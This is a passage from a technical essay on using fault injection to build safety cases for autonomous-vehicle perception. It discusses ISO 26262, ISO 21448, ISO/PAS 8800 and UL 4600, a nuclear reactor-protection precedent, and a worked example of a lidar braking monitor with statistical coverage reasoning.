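| *s₁* | Partly, with wrong outputs in a closed-loop simulation | How often each traffic situation occurs |
| *r* | No | Labelled recordings and test drives |
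| *s₂* | Partly, in the same simulation | Realistic misperceptions, for example from an error model fitted to recordings |

One set of closed-loop experiments can help estimate both chances of harm, *s₁* and *s₂*. If the planner receives only an object list, a pedestrian missing from that list at a given moment has the same effect whether a bit flip or a dark coat caused the omission. The two values still differ because the two causes produce different errors at different moments. The collision results in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* could in principle help estimate both, but only for one intersection and one simple controller.

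The largest term in the example depends on *r*, which injection cannot measure. The bound for tests without failures requires 30,000 hours of driving without a serious misperception to support a rate below one in 10,000 hours at 95% confidence. Someone also has to check the system's output during those hours against what was really on the road, or misperceptions will go uncounted.

### What the standards cover

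ISO 26262 is the main standard for the functional safety of road vehicles. It covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems, so it mainly addresses the hardware term and mistakes in development. It assigns safety requirements an *automotive safety integrity level*, or ASIL, from A to D, with D the strictest. The second edition (ISO, 2018) replaced the first edition of 2011, extended the standard to trucks and buses, and updated the target values for hardware. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) gives 2027 as the expected year of the third edition and lists artificial intelligence among the topics that edition needs to cover.

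ISO 26262 uses fault injection to assess how effective safety mechanisms are and to demonstrate that developers have implemented the safety requirements correctly, according to *Using Fault Injection to Verify an AUTOSAR Application*. AUTOSAR is a common software architecture for vehicle computers. *Virtualized Fault Injection Methods in the Context of the ISO 26262 Standard* explains that, at system level, the first edition highly recommends injection at ASIL C and D for safety measures that normal operation does not invoke. For software in the 2018 edition, Parasoft, a maker of testing tools, lists injection as recommended at ASIL A and B and highly recommended at C and D.

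A developer may use methods other than the recommended ones, but must justify the choice. Piper, Winter and colleagues point out in *On the Effective Use of Fault Injection* that ISO 26262 gives very limited guidance on how to design and carry out the experiments, and that most work on AUTOSAR systems therefore uses standard fault models such as bit flips. Two manufacturers can thus follow the same recommendation with very different sets of faults, and their percentages will not be comparable.

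For hardware, the most important result is often *diagnostic coverage*, the share of a component's failure rate that safety mechanisms detect or control. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) describes it as often the deciding factor in meeting an ASIL, and says exhaustive injection takes too many resources for complex automotive chips. It proposes a program that learns to choose the next fault by how much coverage the injection adds relative to the resources it uses. As with other guided searches, the share of injected faults that the mechanisms detect does not estimate diagnostic coverage unless the analyst corrects for how the program chose the faults.

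ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the *safety of the intended functionality*, meaning hazards that arise without a malfunction, from functional insufficiencies or foreseeable misuse. It classifies driving scenarios as known or unknown and as hazardous or not. Developers try to make the known hazardous scenarios safe and to discover the unknown ones. A pedestrian missed by a working detector falls under this standard, as does the term *r* × *s₂*. Diagnostic coverage does not apply to such a miss because there is no failure to diagnose.

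ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, covers insufficient outputs as well as systematic errors and random hardware errors in trained components, and it extends the safety work to the training data. UL 4600, first published in 2020, applies to automated products without a human driver and centres on the safety case. It requires developers to argue that the whole system is acceptably safe but does not prescribe a single technique for showing it. Developers can use injection results to support part of this argument, but they have to show which part.

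The British standards body, BSI (2023), defines fault injection testing for automated vehicles broadly, as the deliberate insertion of faults, errors or failures to observe how the driving system, the safety driver or both respond. Deleting a pedestrian from the object list fits this definition, since a missed pedestrian is a failure of perception. A developer can therefore use the term "fault injection" for experiments that support quite different terms of the sum, and a reader of the safety case should check which experiments were run.

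### A precedent from nuclear power

The American research offers a precedent for using coverage estimates in a regulator's review. Nuclear engineers assess plants with *probabilistic risk assessment*, which combines the chances of many component failures to estimate the chance of an accident. In 2012, these assessments did not yet model digital instrumentation and control systems, and specialists had not agreed on how to model them. The University of Virginia team therefore investigated whether injection could supply the missing coverage factors.

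The team programmed two commercial systems as reactor protection systems, to shut a reactor down if coolant flow, pressure or temperature left the safe range. They generated realistic inputs with TRACE, the regulator's plant simulator, which could also simulate accidents such as a large break in a coolant pipe. Up to half of the executable system code in the two systems served to detect, isolate or mitigate faults, so testing only normal operation would leave much of that code untested.

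Injection results also had a definite purpose under US rules. One standard the rules cite, IEEE 603, requires a safety system to perform its functions despite any single detectable failure, together with all failures that nobody could have detected beforehand. Injection can test this directly, because an engineer can create the failure and observe whether the reactor still shuts down.

The team presented injection as a supplement to existing reviews. Reports in this series are not legally binding, and those by contractors do not necessarily express the regulator's views. The work is therefore a precedent for a method of gathering evidence, but not for granting a licence based on a coverage figure. For budget reasons, the test systems also lacked some of the redundant modules of a real plant.

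Two features of the nuclear case do not apply to a camera on a city street. An engineer can calculate from three measurements whether the reactor should shut down, so every run has a clear correct answer. A physical model of the plant can also generate the inputs for normal operation and for the accidents the designers considered, but no comparable model generates everything a pedestrian might wear, carry or do. The method transfers best to the parts of a vehicle that resemble a protection system, such as a simple monitor that stops the car when perception appears to have failed.

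### A claim about a perception monitor

Consider a monitor that uses the lidar to look for anything solid in the car's path. If the detector's object list has nothing in that place, the monitor brakes. A small part of a safety case for it might look like this, again with invented figures:

| Part of the argument | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | When a hardware fault makes the detector lose a pedestrian in the car's path, the monitor starts braking within half a second in at least 99% of cases. |
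| Evidence | Injected faults had this effect in 10,000 simulated runs, and the monitor braked in time in 9,950 of them. |
| Further evidence | In drives without faults, the monitor braked needlessly less than once per 1,000 hours. |
| Assumptions | Real faults resemble the injected ones, the test scenes resemble those in operation, and the car runs the versions that the engineers tested. |

The figure for needless braking is essential, because a monitor that braked all the time would have perfect coverage. The measured coverage is 99.5%, with 95% confidence limits of about 99.4% and 99.6%, so the sample is large enough for the claim. Gräfe and colleagues want a safety case to quantify silent errors separately from the faults that a network tolerates by itself. The fragment therefore includes only runs in which the detector lost the pedestrian.

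If the claim holds, the monitor reduces the rate of unhandled wrong outputs from hardware faults from 10⁻⁸ to 5 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour. This hardly changes the total in the earlier sum. If the monitor also caught half of the misperceptions that occur without a fault, it would cut the total almost in half. The injection evidence does not show that it would catch them, because the 99.5% applies only to wrong outputs caused by hardware faults.

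### Faults that the campaign left out

A critic of the claim can object that the injected faults were unrepresentative. For example, the engineers may have flipped only single bits in weights. A fault in service could also stop the accelerator, so that the planner keeps receiving an old object list, or disable both the detector and the monitor if they share a chip.

Even a small share of faults of untested kinds could make the claim of 99% coverage false. If the monitor catches 99.5% of faults of the tested kinds and none of the others, coverage falls below 99% once the untested kinds make up more than about 0.5% of real faults. If they make up 20% and the monitor catches half of them, coverage is 0.8 × 0.995 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 89.6%.

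The engineers can reply by injecting each class of fault separately and weighting the results with field data. Where they have no field data, they can restrict the claim to single-bit errors in the network's weights and cover other faults in other ways, such as running the monitor on its own processor. The narrower claim is easier to defend.

### Blind spots that the monitor shares

A more serious objection is that the 10,000 runs contain only pedestrians that the detector can normally recognise, because a fault can make it lose a pedestrian only if it would have found that pedestrian without the fault. The runs exclude the pedestrians it misses anyway, and those may be difficult for the monitor too. For example, a small, distant person in dark clothing may stand out poorly in the camera image and also return few laser pulses.

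Suppose the detector misses 2% of pedestrians when no fault is present. If the monitor misses 0.5% of those, both miss one pedestrian in 10,000. But if the monitor misses 40% of them, both miss 0.8%, or one in 125, which is 80 times as many. The injection campaign would not have revealed this difference.

The engineers should collect recordings in which the working detector missed a pedestrian and count how many of these misses the monitor catches. Deleting pedestrians from the object list at random does not solve the problem, because most of the deleted pedestrians will be easy to see. Testing on recorded misses requires no injected fault, addresses the larger term of the sum, and can show whether the monitor and the detector fail independently.

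A different sensor helps, as does a monitor that checks for any solid obstacle without having to recognise it as a pedestrian. A second network trained on the same images is a weaker safeguard, because both networks may fail on cases missing from those images. Even different sensors can fail together, for example in strong light.

### Combinations that nobody tried

The fragment treats one hardware fault at a time, but on the road a fault may coincide with rain, a half-hidden pedestrian and a worn brake. With 20 kinds of fault, 20 kinds of weather and 50 traffic situations, there are 20,000 combinations. Supporting 99% coverage in each would take about 300 runs of each combination without a miss, or six million runs in total. The list would still omit any condition the engineers had not thought of.

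The monitor may also have failed unnoticed. The University of Virginia team warns that an undetected fault can remain dormant until another event activates it, leaving the system with two faults at once when its designers may have prepared for only one. Suppose the monitor fails silently once per million hours and nobody tests it during the 10,000 hours the car is in use. The chance that it has already failed when the car needs it, averaged over that period, is about 0.5%, the same as the share of faults it missed in the campaign. A self-test each time the car starts would make this chance negligible, and injection is a good way to check that the self-test works.

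Engineers can concentrate on the combinations that analysis suggests are dangerous and use guided search for the rest. They can also limit the conditions in which the vehicle may operate. A claim that applies only to dry roads in daylight requires testing fewer combinations, provided that the vehicle reliably detects when those conditions end.

### When the network changes

Developers retrain perception networks to correct mistakes and add new data. Retraining changes the weights, and this affects which bit flips are dangerous and how close each detection is to its threshold. The old value of *p* therefore no longer describes the network in the car, even if the code and chip stay the same. Retraining invalidates some of the evidence more than the rest.

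| Evidence | Does it survive retraining? |
|---|---|
| Rate of hardware faults | Yes, if the chip and its operating conditions are unchanged |
| Chance that a fault causes a wrong output | No, engineers must estimate it again |
| Limits for range restriction | No, engineers must record the normal activations again |
| Planner's response to a deleted pedestrian | Yes, if the planner is unchanged |
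| Monitor's success on the detector's ordinary misses | No, the new network will miss different pedestrians |

Repeating the whole campaign for every update may be too slow, but a small repeat can be uninformative. If a monitor detects all of 300 injected faults, the bound for tests without failures supports a claim of 99% coverage. However, a monitor that catches 99.5% of faults would detect all 300 only about one time in five, so engineers would need a few thousand injections to confirm a good monitor reliably. Automation and stored fault lists make this practical. If the developers change the layers as well as the weights, the old list may no longer fit the network, and they have to draw a new one.

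Splitting the safety case into separate claims therefore lets engineers who measured the network's errors and the planner's response separately replace one part and keep the other. If they had injected faults into the chip and observed only collisions, they would have a single figure that depends on the whole system, and any update would invalidate it.

### Searching for counterexamples

The missing specification matters less if the aim is to find failures. Philip Koopman, a researcher on the safety of automated vehicles, argues for robustness testing of AI-based systems, and *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* cites him as advocating fault injection to evaluate how they perform under rare or unexpected conditions.

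A robustness test also needs only a partial specification. Engineers can require that the software not crash, or that the car not hit a pedestrian in plain view, without knowing the correct object list for every image. If the car drives safely without a fault but hits the pedestrian with one, they have found a problem. Such rules don't catch mistakes that are harmless in the chosen scenario.

Injection is strongest in this role because one failure can refute a claim that no number of successful runs could prove. If a developer claims that the monitor always brakes in time, a single valid run in which it doesn't is enough to reject the claim. The University of Virginia team applies this reasoning to the models that engineers used during development. If the models predict that a mechanism will detect a fault and the experiment shows that it doesn't, the engineers should doubt the development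 process as well as the mechanism.

The statistical claim in the fragment is harder to refute. One missed fault does not contradict 99% coverage, and neither do the 50 in the evidence. But a failure found by search can still help locate a weakness in the monitor. If all 50 misses occurred when the pedestrian stood beside a metal barrier, the monitor may fail almost every time in that situation, despite its 99% average. The developer should then correct the monitor, exclude the situation from the claim, or show that the fault cannot occur in service.

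A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because its value depends on how good the search was. Developers can test the search by planting known weaknesses in the monitor, as in error seeding. If the search finds 18 of 20 planted weaknesses, a later search that finds nothing justifies some confidence in the monitor. If it finds only four, the search misses most weaknesses, and finding nothing is little evidence that the monitor is sound. But engineers know little about what a learned detector's remaining weaknesses look like, so they cannot easily plant comparable ones.
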